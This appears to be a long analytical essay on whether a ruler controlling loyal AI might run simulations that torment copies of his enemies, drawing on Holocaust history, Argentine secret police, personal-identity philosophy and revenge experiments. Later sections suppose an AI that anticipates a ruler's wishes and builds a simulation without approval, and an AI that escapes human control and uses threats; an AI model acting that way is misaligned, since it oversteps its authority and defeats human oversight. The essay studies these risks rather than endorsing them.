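Shooting people at close range also distressed the killers. After Józefów the policemen drank heavily and hardly spoke, and one woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the barracks ceiling. On 15 August 1941, Heinrich Himmler watched a unit under Artur Nebe shoot about 100 people in Minsk. According to the Holocaust Historical Society, Karl Wolff, an SS liaison officer, recalled that Himmler was badly shaken and told Nebe to find a better method. Wolff had been close to Himmler and may have coloured the story.

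The SS began using vans that pumped carbon monoxide into a sealed compartment. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS developed them because of the psychological effect of mass shootings on the shooters and because the shootings used so many men, guns and vehicles. The vans disappointed many of their users because they were slow, the crews could hear people screaming inside, and somebody had to unload the bodies. Some units went back to shooting, and others forced Jewish prisoners to unload the bodies.

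The killers' distress therefore changed how the SS murdered people but did little to stop the murders. The new method was often worse for the victims, since gas took longer to kill than a bullet in the neck. The episode also shows that a regime can deal with squeamish staff by putting more distance between them and the people they hurt. Software could increase that distance until no human had to see or hear the victims.

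### Career pressure in Argentina's secret police

Two of the men who refused to shoot at Józefów later explained that they had trades or businesses at home and did not need promotion in the police. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2020) tested whether career pressure makes people willing to do such work. They studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit at the centre of the kidnappings, torture and killings in Argentina between 1975 and 1983.

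Records show that of the 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 served in Battalion 601. The army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion, so those with poor grades had reason to worry. An infantry officer who finished top of his class had a 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9 percent for one who finished last.

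Serving in the battalion helped officers' careers. Compared with officers who had similar records, its members stayed in the army about 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks. Weak graduates were also more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings and killings. Secret police work was hard on people, and good officers with better options had little reason to volunteer.

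Scharpf and Gläßel had no measure of personality, so they cannot rule out that some of these officers were sadists or that sadists do badly at military academies. Also, about nine in ten of the weakest graduates never joined. But the result is strong evidence that a regime can staff a torture unit by offering ordinary rewards. Their 2026 book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, adds case studies from other countries. Scharpf told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that the same logic applies in democracies, terrorist groups and even companies.

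If rulers could always hire torturers, a shortage of willing staff never limited them much, and loyal AI would remove less of an obstacle than people tend to assume. This also counts against premise 1, because a lack of willing jailers cannot explain why Stalin and Hitler had most of their rivals killed so soon.

Much of the suffering in secret prisons may have come from staff who hurt prisoners unasked, to impress their superiors. AI jailers with no careers to advance might hurt prisoners only when told to. A regime that replaced its torturers with machines could therefore become less cruel, unless the ruler personally wanted cruelty.

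### Bodies, money, secrets and old age

Past rulers could make a person suffer only until that person died, and torture can kill a prisoner before the torturers have finished. Marshal Vasily Blyukher, one of the Soviet Union's most senior commanders, died in an NKVD prison in November 1938, eighteen days after his arrest, following repeated beatings. Interrogators can revive a prisoner who faints, as the Gestapo did with Schlabrendorff, but they cannot do it indefinitely.

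Money was a weaker limit. From 1966 to 1987, Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, was the only inmate of Spandau prison in Berlin, and four governments took turns guarding him. A state can afford to hold one hated enemy for decades, but it would struggle to pay for holding hundreds of thousands of people the same way.

Leaks sometimes forced a regime to change course. The Nazis tried to keep their murder of patients with disabilities secret, but families grew suspicious when officials reported that people who no longer had an appendix had died of appendicitis. In August 1941 Bishop Clemens August von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit, and Hitler officially halted the programme three weeks later. The protest achieved less than the timing suggests, because the programme had already killed about 70,000 people, roughly what its planners had intended, and doctors went on killing patients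 more quietly.

Fear of later punishment has a mixed record. Trapp's driver remembered him saying later that if "this Jewish business" was ever avenged, the Germans would need mercy. His battalion still went on clearing ghettos and shooting Jews in the months after Józefów, and Poland executed him after the war. Scharpf and Gläßel doubt that the threat of trials would leave a regime without torturers, because those with the worst career prospects would still take the risk. The threat can work better on a head of state who expects to lose a war. Miklós Horthy, Hungary's regent, stopped the deportation of Jews in July 1944, after President Roosevelt had warned that those responsible would not escape punishment. Hungary had already deported more than 430,000 people, but most of Budapest's Jews were still in the city.

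Foreign armies have ended several cruel regimes, usually for reasons other than the cruelty. Idi Amin murdered his own subjects for eight years without provoking an invasion, and Tanzanian troops drove him out of Uganda in April 1979 only after he had invaded Tanzania.

The most reliable limit on a ruler's cruelty was the ruler's own death. In January 1953 Soviet newspapers accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders. Khrushchev later said Stalin had personally ordered interrogators to beat the doctors. Stalin died in March, and his successors released the surviving doctors in April.

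### The same limits with loyal AI

A ruler with loyal AI could use it to guard human prisoners or to run simulated ones. These would remove different limits:

| Limit | Human prisoners with machine guards | Simulated prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse or break down | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Victims faint or die | Remains, though medicine could delay death | Vanishes, since the ruler can restart them |
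| Prisons cost money | Weakens | Becomes a cost in computing power |
| Secrets leak | Weakens | Weakens further, with no bodies or cells to find |
| Officials fear trials | Vanishes, except for the ruler and any remaining aides | The same |
| Foreign armies intervene | Remains | Remains, but they may never learn of it |
| The ruler grows old | Weakens if AI can prolong life or keep the regime going | The same, and the program could run on after the ruler's death |

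A prison run by machines would, on its own, remove the need for human staff, which has only weakly limited rulers' cruelty. A simulation would also remove the firm limit, which is the victim's death. Punishment simulations are therefore dangerous mainly because they could prolong suffering, and less because rulers would no longer need to find torturers.

AI could also make cruelty easier for a ruler who dislikes thinking about the details. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people given tasks in which cheating earned them money asked AI agents for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. A ruler might likewise order an AI to give traitors what they deserve and leave it to work out what that meant. Cheating for small sums is far less serious than torture, but the SS sought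 the same kind of distance from its victims.

### Limits that would remain

Rivals could still restrain a ruler if several people shared control of the AI. If he needed their consent, they might refuse it, and any of them could expose the simulation to discredit him. These limits would not apply to someone who ruled alone through AI loyal only to him.

Foreign governments could threaten a cruel ruler or pay him to stop. Between the early 1960s and 1989, West Germany bought the freedom of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners for over 3 billion marks, paid mostly in goods. This would work badly for simulated prisoners, because a ruler could sell one copy and secretly keep another, or make new prisoners to sell. Buyers would need to inspect all his computers, which few rulers would accept unless they had been defeated.

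Computing power is scarce, and a ruler would also want it for weapons, research and surveillance. That would limit how many prisoners he could simulate, but it probably wouldn't stop him from simulating any. Suppose he has enough computing power for a billion AI workers and sets aside 0.01 percent of it. He could simulate 100,000 prisoners if each needs as much as one worker, or 1,000 if each is a detailed copy of a brain that needs a hundred times as much. A ruler in a close arms race might be unwilling to spare even 0.01 percent, but one with no serious rival would hardly miss it.

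The last possible obstacle is the AI itself. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have needed in the past, and to refuse to help them even if the request comes from Anthropic. None of the document's seven absolute prohibitions specifically covers cruelty to digital minds, so a refusal to run a punishment simulation would have to come from the model's broader values.

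*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand (2026)* cites experimental evidence that machine agents were substantially more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. A company can also rewrite the rules it gives its AI. An article in Lawfare points out that Anthropic's document, unlike a political constitution, is not meant to limit those who rule. A ruler who trained his own AI could leave such rules out, and one who downloaded an open-weight model could try to train them away. Refusal would most hinder a ruler who depended on someone else's AI.

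Most people would want an AI to refuse an order to torment someone, although an AI that decides which orders to follow poses its own dangers. Premise 2 already assumes that the ruler can count on the AI to obey, so counting the full chance of refusal against premise 5 would count it twice. The remaining possibility is that an AI obeys every other order but refuses to torture. If the first four premises are true, premise 5 is probably true too, at least for a small, hidden simulation.

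### Would the ruler run out of enemies?

A ruler with cheap and thorough surveillance could stop every plot before it began, and most people would soon give up plotting. He might then have few enemies left to punish. This objection is reasonable, since the worst purges have often come from rulers who felt threatened.

But regimes have regularly invented enemies when they had few real ones. Stalin's police filled arrest quotas, Khmer Rouge interrogators at S-21 extracted confessions to imaginary conspiracies, and the Soviet doctors accused of a plot in 1953 were innocent. According to Scharpf and Gläßel, Argentina's junta was convinced that the guerrillas it was fighting were only the visible part of a secret enemy within society. Such a belief can outlast any real opponent, because those who hold it can take a failure to find enemies as a sign that the enemies are well hidden.

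Surveillance can also create offenders by revealing things a ruler would never have known. In February 1945 Soviet agents arrested Alexander Solzhenitsyn, a decorated artillery captain, because censors read his disrespectful remarks about Stalin in letters to a friend. He received eight years in the camps. An AI that listened to every private conversation would find a great many people like him.

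Replacing human officials with AI would remove some of the pressure to invent enemies. Secret policemen needed results to protect their careers, and Stalin's regional chiefs asked for bigger quotas partly to look zealous. An AI without such ambitions might truthfully report that there was no plot. The paranoia would then have to come from the ruler, who might refuse to believe the AI or train it to share his suspicions.

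Even if surveillance left a ruler with very few enemies, it would not reduce the suffering he could cause nearly as much as the number of people he wanted to punish, because he could run thousands of copies of a single prisoner.

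## From grievance to simulated punishment

A ruler gains nothing by running thousands of copies of a prisoner unless hurting the copies satisfies his grievance against the prisoner. Premise 4 is that a ruler's wish for his enemies to suffer extends to simulated people. This is easy to believe of a sadist, who can enjoy a stranger's pain as long as he thinks it is real, but harder of someone who wants revenge on a particular person, because that person may be dead, abroad or asleep in a cell while the copy suffers.

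People who discuss simulated punishment tend to treat three questions as one: whether the copy is the offender, whether it is guilty, and whether the ruler believes that it is. Only the ruler's belief determines whether he orders the punishment. The other two questions still matter a little, because arguments about them show which beliefs a ruler could hold without being confused.

### Is a copy the same person?

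In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people think the traveller wakes up on Mars. Others think the traveller dies and a "mere Replica" wakes up. Parfit explains the disagreement with two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike (qualitatively identical) without being one and the same ball (numerically identical).

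In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit changes the story. A new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. The Replica on Mars feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself, and it won't feel his heart attack. It will live for another forty years after that. Most people conclude that the traveller's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit disagrees. In a later reply to critics (1987), he says it is rational to care about the psychological connections that normally unify a life, such as memory and character. The Replica has all of them, so the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival.

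A punishment simulation turns this comforting idea into a threat. If a ruler copies a prisoner and torments the copy, the prisoner feels none of it. But if Parfit is right, a prisoner who is about to die has reason to dread the copy's torment almost as much as his own. A prisoner who rejects Parfit's view can regard the copy as someone else.

### Would a copy be guilty?

On one common view, people deserve punishment only for what they themselves did. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, tests this view by imagining a person who divides into two, Lefty and Righty. They are separate people, since tickling Lefty makes only Lefty laugh, so the original cannot be identical with both. If desert requires identity, at least one of them is innocent of everything the original did, and a murderer could leave behind two innocent people by dividing. The alternative is that each deserves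 the full punishment, so dividing a person multiplies the punishment deserved. Pummer treats this as a difficulty for believers in desert, but a fanatical retributivist might welcome it, since a thousand copies of a traitor would then deserve a thousand punishments.

*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) argues that any theory of identity faces serious problems if it does not allow one person to become two, especially in punishing crimes. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo (2015) argues that responsibility does not require identity at all. We can be complicit in a past act, or liable for it, without being the agent who performed it, much as one person can share responsibility for what another did.

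Guilt might also be a matter of degree. Parfit (1973) suggested that people deserve less punishment for an old crime if few psychological connections link them to the person who committed it. Siderits (2002) raises the question in *A Puzzle about Punishment* through the real case of a 75-year-old Chicago man who had been in prison for murder since he was 17 and was asking for clemency. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience 58 years after the offence in about three weeks. On Parfit's early view, the case for punishing it would weaken rapidly even if it had been fully guilty at the start.

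A reconstruction that remembers nothing of the offence has the best claim to innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that John Locke held people accountable only for actions they remember as their own. The encyclopedia's article on personal identity quotes him on someone who suffers for deeds he cannot remember: "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?" Locke's question was rhetorical, but a stand-in built for punishment would literally be created miserable.

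An exact copy is harder to judge. It remembers choosing to commit the offence and might choose the same again, but it did not exist at the time. While the original is still alive, it seems more natural to say that only he committed the offence.

### What the ruler would have to believe

A ruler can act on a belief that most philosophers would reject. In online discussions, some people argue that blame belongs to the pattern of connections in a brain, so a copy of that pattern is also to blame. Others reply that nobody jails a man for his identical twin's crime. Nobody knows how many dictators would take each view.

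A dictator who uploaded himself to live forever, as Althaus and Baumann imagine, would have a strong reason to accept that a copy of a person is that person. He would upload himself only if he thought the software would be him, so he could hardly insist that an upload of his rival was somebody else.

A religious ruler might reason differently. Ivan the Terrible, if Bulychev is right about him, wanted to punish his victims' souls. A ruler with similar beliefs might think that a dead man's soul was already with God and that a simulation of him was only an empty likeness.

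The ruler wouldn't have to be certain that the copy was his enemy. If running it took very few resources, he might go ahead while thinking this only fairly likely. The copy's behaviour could also persuade him, because it would be difficult to think of a mind as a stranger if it spoke in the enemy's voice, remembered the quarrel and still defended the enemy's side of it.

### Punishers who felt worse than they expected

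Experiments on revenge cannot test this belief, because no one can give participants a copy of an enemy to punish. But they show what people hope to get from revenge and whether they get it.

*The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) reports an experiment in which 48 students played an investment game in groups of four. Each student received a dollar, which they could keep or invest. The game added 40 percent to whatever the group invested and shared the total equally, so the group did best if everyone invested, but each player did best by holding back. One player was a computer program, though few students suspected it. It urged the others to invest and then stopped investing. It ended up with $5.59 on average, while the students earned $2.51.

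Some students could then pay to fine the other players. Fourteen out of 15 fined the free rider, spending about 51 cents each to take $1.53 from her. This group's mood averaged 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.79 among students who had no chance to punish. A third group, who only imagined fining her, predicted a mood of 4.53. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers were thinking about her more than the others. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that punishing had kept them angry, and that students who could not punish had decided the matter was trivial and moved on.

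Another experiment, with 75 students, compared punishing with watching someone else punish. Students who could fine the free rider themselves again felt worse (3.74) than those who never had the option (4.58). Students who saw another player fine her averaged 4.33, not significantly different from those who saw no punishment. Students asked to predict their feelings expected punishing and watching to be about equally pleasant.

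A ruler's enemies get little protection from these findings, because he decides based on how he expects to feel, and people expect revenge to feel good. In the first experiment, every punisher believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish, so a ruler disappointed by revenge might not learn from it. A ruler who left the details to an AI would resemble the students who watched, in that he might avoid the bad mood but wouldn't gain much pleasure.

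Later research suggests that revenge is more pleasant than these experiments indicate. *Sweet or Bitter?*, by Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik, combined 98 samples totalling 14,238 participants. Revenge had a small correlation of 0.19 with positive feelings, accounting for less than 4 percent of the variation in how good people felt, and no clear relationship with negative feelings. Taking or imagining revenge was pleasant, but watching it was not, and the pleasure soon faded. Revenge felt bad only in studies that were not preregistered, which is a reason to trust the unpleasant results less. Revenge was more pleasant between groups than between individuals, which is worrying when the avenger leads a movement.

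Some people like revenge much more than others do. The Psychologist describes a study in which participants could blast noise at either of two players, one of whom had provoked them. The researchers measured mood indirectly, by asking whether unfamiliar Chinese characters looked pleasant. Only participants who tended to punish the provoker found the characters more pleasant after punishing him than after punishing the other player. In a follow-up, the same revenge-seekers responded even more positively when nobody was punished. According to the German science news service idw, the researchers concluded that revenge is "neither wholly sweet nor wholly bitter".

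### Making the offender understand

The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues compared two hypotheses about why revenge sometimes satisfies. If avengers want comparative suffering, it should be enough for the offender to suffer as they did, even through bad luck. If avengers want understanding, the offender must realise that the suffering is a response to what he did.

Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, varied both the cause of the offender's suffering and whether he signalled that he understood why he was suffering. They measured how readily participants recognised words related to aggression, on the theory that people recognise such words less readily once they have achieved an aggressive goal. The signs of a completed goal were strongest when participants had taken revenge and the offender signalled that he understood why.

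*What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) reports three follow-up experiments, which *What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) describes in detail. In the first, 83 students received an unfairly low mark, supposedly from a fellow student, that reduced their pay. Some could cut the marker's pay in return, while others saw the marker lose money in a lottery. The two groups were equally satisfied, which favours comparative suffering. But among students who took revenge, those who received a message showing that the marker recognised his wrongdoing tended to be more satisfied.

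The other two experiments gave clearer results. In one, a lottery took course credit from an unfair partner or gave the partner more. Participants were more pleased by the partner's loss than by his gain only if he sent a message admitting he deserved it. In the other, participants solved anagrams with a partner who then proposed to keep most of the raffle tickets they had earned together. Those who cut the partner's share were more satisfied than those who didn't, but again only if the partner's message showed understanding.

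Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, found that victims were most satisfied when the offender's reply also showed a change in moral attitude. Once participants knew what kind of reply they would get, they could predict their satisfaction accurately, unlike the students in the investment game.

What people will give up to be understood is a stronger test than what they say about their satisfaction. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It’s Not about the Money. It’s about Sending a Message!*, paired people online to share 50 small tasks for equal pay. One partner could choose only between two unfair divisions, leaving the other with 40 or 45 of the tasks, but the other partner did not know that the choice was rigged. The victim then learned that both of them would get a surprise bonus of a dollar, and could leave the unfair partner's bonus alone, cut it by 50 cents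 or cut it by 90 cents. The researchers attached different messages to the 50-cent cut:

| Message sent with the 50-cent cut | Victims who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

Many victims evidently preferred a milder punishment with an explanation to a harsher one without. Telling the unfair partner only that there had been a cut, which should hurt without explaining why, made no significant difference. Molnar and colleagues found little evidence of a desire merely to make the offender suffer. They also asked 194 people to imagine a similar situation in which they could choose any cut and any message. Among those who took away the whole bonus, 72 percent sent an explanation, but 23 percent sent no message. One of them wrote that the partner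 did not deserve an explanation. A ruler who thought like this minority might be content to punish a mind that did not know why it was being punished.

For most avengers, memory should matter a lot. A copy that remembers the offence can understand why it is suffering, argue about it and perhaps repent, while a reconstruction without that memory can only repeat what its makers told it to believe. A false memory would be no better if the ruler knew it was false, because he would be hearing his own accusation repeated, which an actor could do just as well.

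However, engineers could satisfy a ruler with a convincing confession from a simulation that has no mind. In Gollwitzer's experiments, messages of understanding satisfied the people who believed them, even though the researchers had written the messages and the partner did not exist.

Even a copy with perfect memories might not satisfy a ruler who thinks of it as a substitute. *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet* (Gollwitzer, 2018) reports three studies of revenge on a member of the offender's group instead of the offender. This revenge was satisfying when the group still existed in its original form, but not when the offender had left or the group had broken up. It was most satisfying when both the offender and the substitute understood the reason for it. *Revenge tastes sweet* (2015), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, also found it more satisfying when the group was close-knit.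 Avengers seem to use the substitute to send the offender a message, and a dead offender cannot receive one. A ruler who regards a copy as his enemy's relative or twin would therefore get little satisfaction from punishing it after the enemy's death.

This evidence comes mainly from students and online volunteers who lost small sums, and none of it comes from dictators with long-held hatreds. It supports premise 4 if a ruler believes the copy is his enemy, and counts against it if he doesn't. It has little bearing on sadists or fanatical retributivists.

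### Five paths to a punishment simulation

A grievance could lead to a punishment simulation in at least five ways, each of which depends on different beliefs and different technology.

| Path | Target | Motive | Nearest precedent | Technical need | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonging a sentence | A living prisoner | Revenge or retribution | Rudolf Hess's decades in Spandau | Emulation of the prisoner's own brain | The ruler must accept the emulation as the prisoner |
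| Bringing back the dead | An enemy who died unpunished | Revenge | The trial of Pope Formosus's corpse | A preserved brain, or a mind built from records | The ruler knows where its memories came from |
| Simulating relatives | An exile or rebel, through the family | Coercion or revenge | Arrests of exiles' relatives | Likenesses the exile would recognise | A bluff is cheaper |
| A penal institution | Everyone convicted of certain offences | Retribution and deterrence | North Korea's prison camps | Cheap emulation on a large scale | The state must prefer it to prison or execution |
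| An AI that acts unasked | Anyone the ruler seems to hate | The AI's guess at the ruler's wishes | Nazi officials who anticipated Hitler | AI that can start projects without approval | The AI must infer a wish for hidden suffering |

Prolonging a living prisoner's sentence requires the smallest change in what the ruler believes. He already holds the right person and only has to believe that the person continues in software. Since scanning destroys the brain, there would be no original left in a cell to make him doubt it. The emulation would also remember the offence. However, this path needs the most demanding technology. It also needs a ruler who sees a hated rival's death as an escape, which Stalin and Hitler did not.

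Carlsmith and colleagues recall that after a student at Virginia Tech murdered 32 people and killed himself in 2007, some people lamented that his death had robbed the survivors of revenge. A ruler who felt the same about a dead assassin might want to bring him back. If nobody had preserved the assassin's brain, the ruler would have to settle for a reconstruction with partly invented memories, which might not deceive him. Such a reconstruction is most likely to appeal to someone who doesn't examine it closely, perhaps because he cares more about the ceremony of punishment than about punishing the real assassin.

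A regime that wanted to silence an exile could threaten to hurt a simulation of the exile's mother. The threat would work only if the exile heard about it, recognised her and thought she could suffer. A program that feels nothing could meet all three conditions, so the regime would not need to run a real mind. It might run one anyway if the exile's allies had some way of checking, or if the most convincing likeness turned out to be able to feel. Going by the findings on displaced revenge, a ruler who wanted the relatives as victims rather than hostages would want the exile to know, and would lose most of his reason to continue once the exile was dead.

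A penal institution run by officials could cause more suffering than the other paths, because it would not depend on anyone's hatred lasting. A ruler might found it in anger, or a legislature to make long sentences cheaper, and officials would then process convicts routinely. Saydnaya shows how much pain a prison can cause without a ruler asking for it. The institution would need a legal doctrine that a copy may serve the original's sentence, and Pummer's puzzle suggests how a court might reach one. But a state that wants to be rid of convicts can execute them, and a state that wants their labour has no reason to torment them. Simulated convicts could be made to work, as inmates of North Korea's camps are, though an AI built for the job would presumably do it better.

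In the last path, an AI simulates the punishment without the ruler ever having thought about copies. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told colleagues that it was everyone's duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer, used the phrase to explain how Nazi policy grew more extreme without detailed orders from the top. An AI trained to anticipate a ruler's wishes might similarly act without orders after hearing him say that a traitor should suffer forever. It would have to take the remark literally, decide that a simulated traitor would do, and use computing power on something he hadn't requested and might never see. A well-made assistant would ask first, but one trained mainly to please him might learn that he disliked being asked and go ahead without checking.

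### Would a convincing depiction be enough?

A ruler might be satisfied with a film of his enemy suffering, so that no engineer would have to make a mind. Some evidence supports this. In *Call for unpublished papers*, Dyduch-Hazar and Kjærvik (2024) asked other researchers for data on the effects of revenge, and their examples included sticking pins in a doll that represents the offender. Their later analysis found that just imagining revenge is pleasant. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* adds that imaginary acts of aggression can reduce aggressive thoughts.

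Other experiments point the other way. Carlsmith and colleagues describe a study by the psychologist Brad Bushman in which students received an insulting assessment of an essay and then hit a punching bag. Hitting the bag made them more aggressive towards the person who had insulted them, and those who pictured that person while hitting it became more aggressive still. A ruler who attacked images of his enemy might similarly want something more real. But this is also a difficulty for premise 4, because a simulated person may still be only a substitute, and if substitutes don't satisfy the ruler, he has less reason to build one that can suffer.

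The best reply to the objection is that a depiction of suffering cannot satisfy some motives. A fanatical retributivist thinks the enemy deserves to suffer, and a film of suffering doesn't give anyone what they deserve. A sadist who knew the film was fake wouldn't be satisfied either. But the long history of executions in effigy suggests that a depiction may be enough for ordinary vengefulness, so the objection can't be dismissed in that case.

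### A secret that deters nobody

McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, argues that "revenge wants deterrence", meaning that the desire for revenge is useful because it teaches others not to harm the avenger. If so, a punishment simulation that nobody knows about would deter no one, and a sensible ruler would not bother with one.

This confuses the purpose of a desire with what the person wants. People enjoy sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they still enjoy it when it does them no good. Molnar and colleagues found that deterrence could not explain why their participants wanted offenders to understand. Some participants who imagined taking away the whole bonus also chose to keep the punishment hidden, so it could not teach the offender anything.

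A ruler could also announce the simulation to deter rebels. Those who expected to die for their cause might hesitate if they thought they could be punished after death. But a bluff might again be enough, since a rumour of the simulation might frighten people as much as the simulation itself. A regime would need to build it only if it expected defectors or spies to expose the bluff.

### Anger that fades

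Anger often weakens once the offender has suffered. In *What stops revenge taking?*, Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer compared the punishments participants chose before and after seeing an opponent's reaction. Seeing the opponent in pain reduced further punishment most, while sadness and verbal signs of suffering had no such effect. In *Facing Enemies*, Mitschke measured facial muscle activity and found that the opponent's pain first gave participants pleasure and then led them to punish less. An avenger like this wants a limited amount of suffering and would eventually switch the simulation off.

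Some people find it harder to stop. *The pleasure of revenge predicts both vengeful and benevolent motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mroziński and Golec de Zavala, 2024) found that, among 860 people, those who enjoyed revenge more were afterwards both more vengeful and more benevolent towards the person who had provoked them. Serious injuries may also prolong a grievance. *Feelings of Revenge and Posttraumatic Stress Reactions in Victims of Violent Crimes* found that, among 174 victims, those with stronger feelings of revenge had more intrusive memories of the crime.

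The most serious reply is that software can run much faster than a human mind. If a ruler ran a copy of his enemy at a thousand times human speed and forgave him after a week, the copy would already have been punished for 19 years. The ruler might also forget about the copy without ever forgiving his enemy, and the program could keep running until somebody decided to stop it. Somebody has to keep deciding to hold a human prisoner, because he needs food every day.

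### Rulers with other aims

Most rulers spend their time trying to stay in power, get rich, win wars and be admired. Tormenting a defeated rival does little to further these aims, and could embarrass them if discovered. This probably explains why so many dictators let harmless enemies live quietly in exile.

The objection weakens once a ruler can order a punishment simulation in one sentence and return to his other plans. He would still have to think of it and care enough to give the order. Many people hold grudges they would never spend even a minute acting on. A ruler's other aims therefore make a punishment simulation less likely, but don't rule it out if he has a strong grudge.

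### Time to reflect

A ruler who lived for centuries with a very capable AI adviser would have plenty of time to change his mind. He might notice that his copies had committed no offence, or conclude that nobody deserves to suffer. *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment* explains that Parfit came to reject desert, but argues that he was inconsistent in still thinking that some punishment could be fair. Even cruel people may have doubts about their cruelty. In a study cited in *What is malevolence?*, people with relatively high levels of dark traits disliked those traits less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the likeability scale.

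Some people, however, endorse their own cruelty and regard empathy as weakness. Many fanatical ideologies also treat doubt as treason, and a fanatical ruler could have his AI trained to defend his beliefs and supply new arguments whenever the old ones failed. Reflection would also have to come early, because a ruler who repented after a hundred years could stop the simulation but not undo what the minds inside it had already been through.

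## How rulers compare with other possible builders

Others besides rulers might simulate a mind in order to hurt it. Sadists could do it at home, a public could vote for it, and an AI might do it to win a conflict. Some of these simulations would not strictly be punishment simulations, since a sadist may torment a mind that represents nobody, and neither would one in which a researcher hurts a mind by accident. But the suffering could be just as bad, so an assessment of whether rulers are likely builders should compare them with all these groups.

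### Private sadists

Some people already say online that they enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or distressing scenes. Nobody has shown that these characters feel anything. If later programs did, anyone with a good enough computer could torment one in private. People can already torture animals in secret easily, but an animal's body limits how much it can suffer and for how long.

A private owner would have far less computing power than a ruler, but there could be many such owners. If 100,000 of them each punished one simulated mind, they would match a ruler with 100,000 simulated prisoners, and they would be only about one in 80,000 people alive today.

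Police could arrest these offenders, and companies that rent out computers could refuse to run their programs. Detecting programs that offenders run on their own machines would be harder and might require monitoring what everyone runs at home, which would give a future dictator an effective surveillance system.

### Believers and voters

Althaus and his later co-authors surveyed people in six countries. In each country, between 11 and 25 percent consistently supported creating a hell for some part of humanity, although online answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Most of these people could not build one alone, but a sect could pool its members' money and skills, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

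Believers might also try to make a scripture come true. The Islamic State committed fighters to Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because it was the prophesied site of a final battle. A similar wish could lead a sect to build the hell its texts describe. An AI too eager to please might even build one unasked. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven can see the sufferings of the damned, so an AI that built the paradise a believer expected might include the damned for him to see. An AI with any concern for suffering would use figures that felt nothing, since they would look the same to him.

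Voters would have a whole state's resources. They might begin with a law covering a few notorious murderers and extend it after each new outrage. Democracies have some protection against this. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but a court would have to accept that the ban protects an emulation. Voters can also change their minds, and journalists could investigate a public programme much more easily than a dictator's secret one.

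### AI systems and researchers

An AI that hated no one could still threaten to make simulated people suffer until an opponent who cared about them gave way. It would gain nothing from the suffering itself, but it might carry out one threat to make the next one credible. Training could also make an AI spiteful, because a reputation for spite is sometimes an advantage in competitive games. If such an AI had escaped human control, probably only another AI could stop it.

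The danger from mistakes in an AI's values overlaps with the danger from rulers. If engineers made a small mistake while trying to give an AI good values, much of the good might be lost, but if they were trying to give it a cruel ruler's values, the result could still be very cruel, and the ruler might no longer be able to switch it off.

Researchers and companies have no wish to hurt anybody, but they could easily cause the most suffering. Suppose a company ran a billion digital minds and its training methods made 1 percent of them suffer. It would have 10 million victims, a hundred times as many as the ruler with 100,000 prisoners. This harm is also the easiest to prevent, because most companies would presumably accept a cheap fix once they knew about it.

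| Builder | Motive | Means | Possible scale | How easily others could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with unchecked control of AI | Revenge, retribution or sadism | A state's computers and loyal AI | Very large | Hardly at all from inside the country |
| Private sadist | Enjoyment | A home or rented computer | Small for each person, large in total | One at a time, with intrusive monitoring |
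| Sect that wants a hell | Belief that the wicked deserve it | Members' money and skills | Moderate, unless it captures a state | Fairly easily, if police notice |
| Voting public | Anger at criminals | A state's computers | Large if the law spreads | Through courts and later elections |
| AI in a conflict | Winning | Whatever the AI controls | Possibly the largest | Before its release, but perhaps not afterwards |
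| Researcher or company | None; the suffering is a by-product | Large data centres | Very large | Easily, once people recognise the suffering |

Accidental suffering is probably more likely than a ruler's punishment simulation, and cruelty by private individuals may be too. Rulers are distinctive because one person could have a strong motive, enormous means and protection from anyone who objected. A ruler could therefore do far more deliberate harm than any other human being.

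### Belief, cruelty or power

People who worry about rulers disagree about what makes them dangerous. Althaus and his later co-authors stress fanatical belief and malevolence, and the post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* suggests that fanaticism may be the more worrying. Fanatics may be harder to bargain with, because they would see a bribe to leave their victims alone as a betrayal of their cause, while a selfish sadist might accept it.

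As historical evidence, they argue that fanatical ideologies helped cause eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War.

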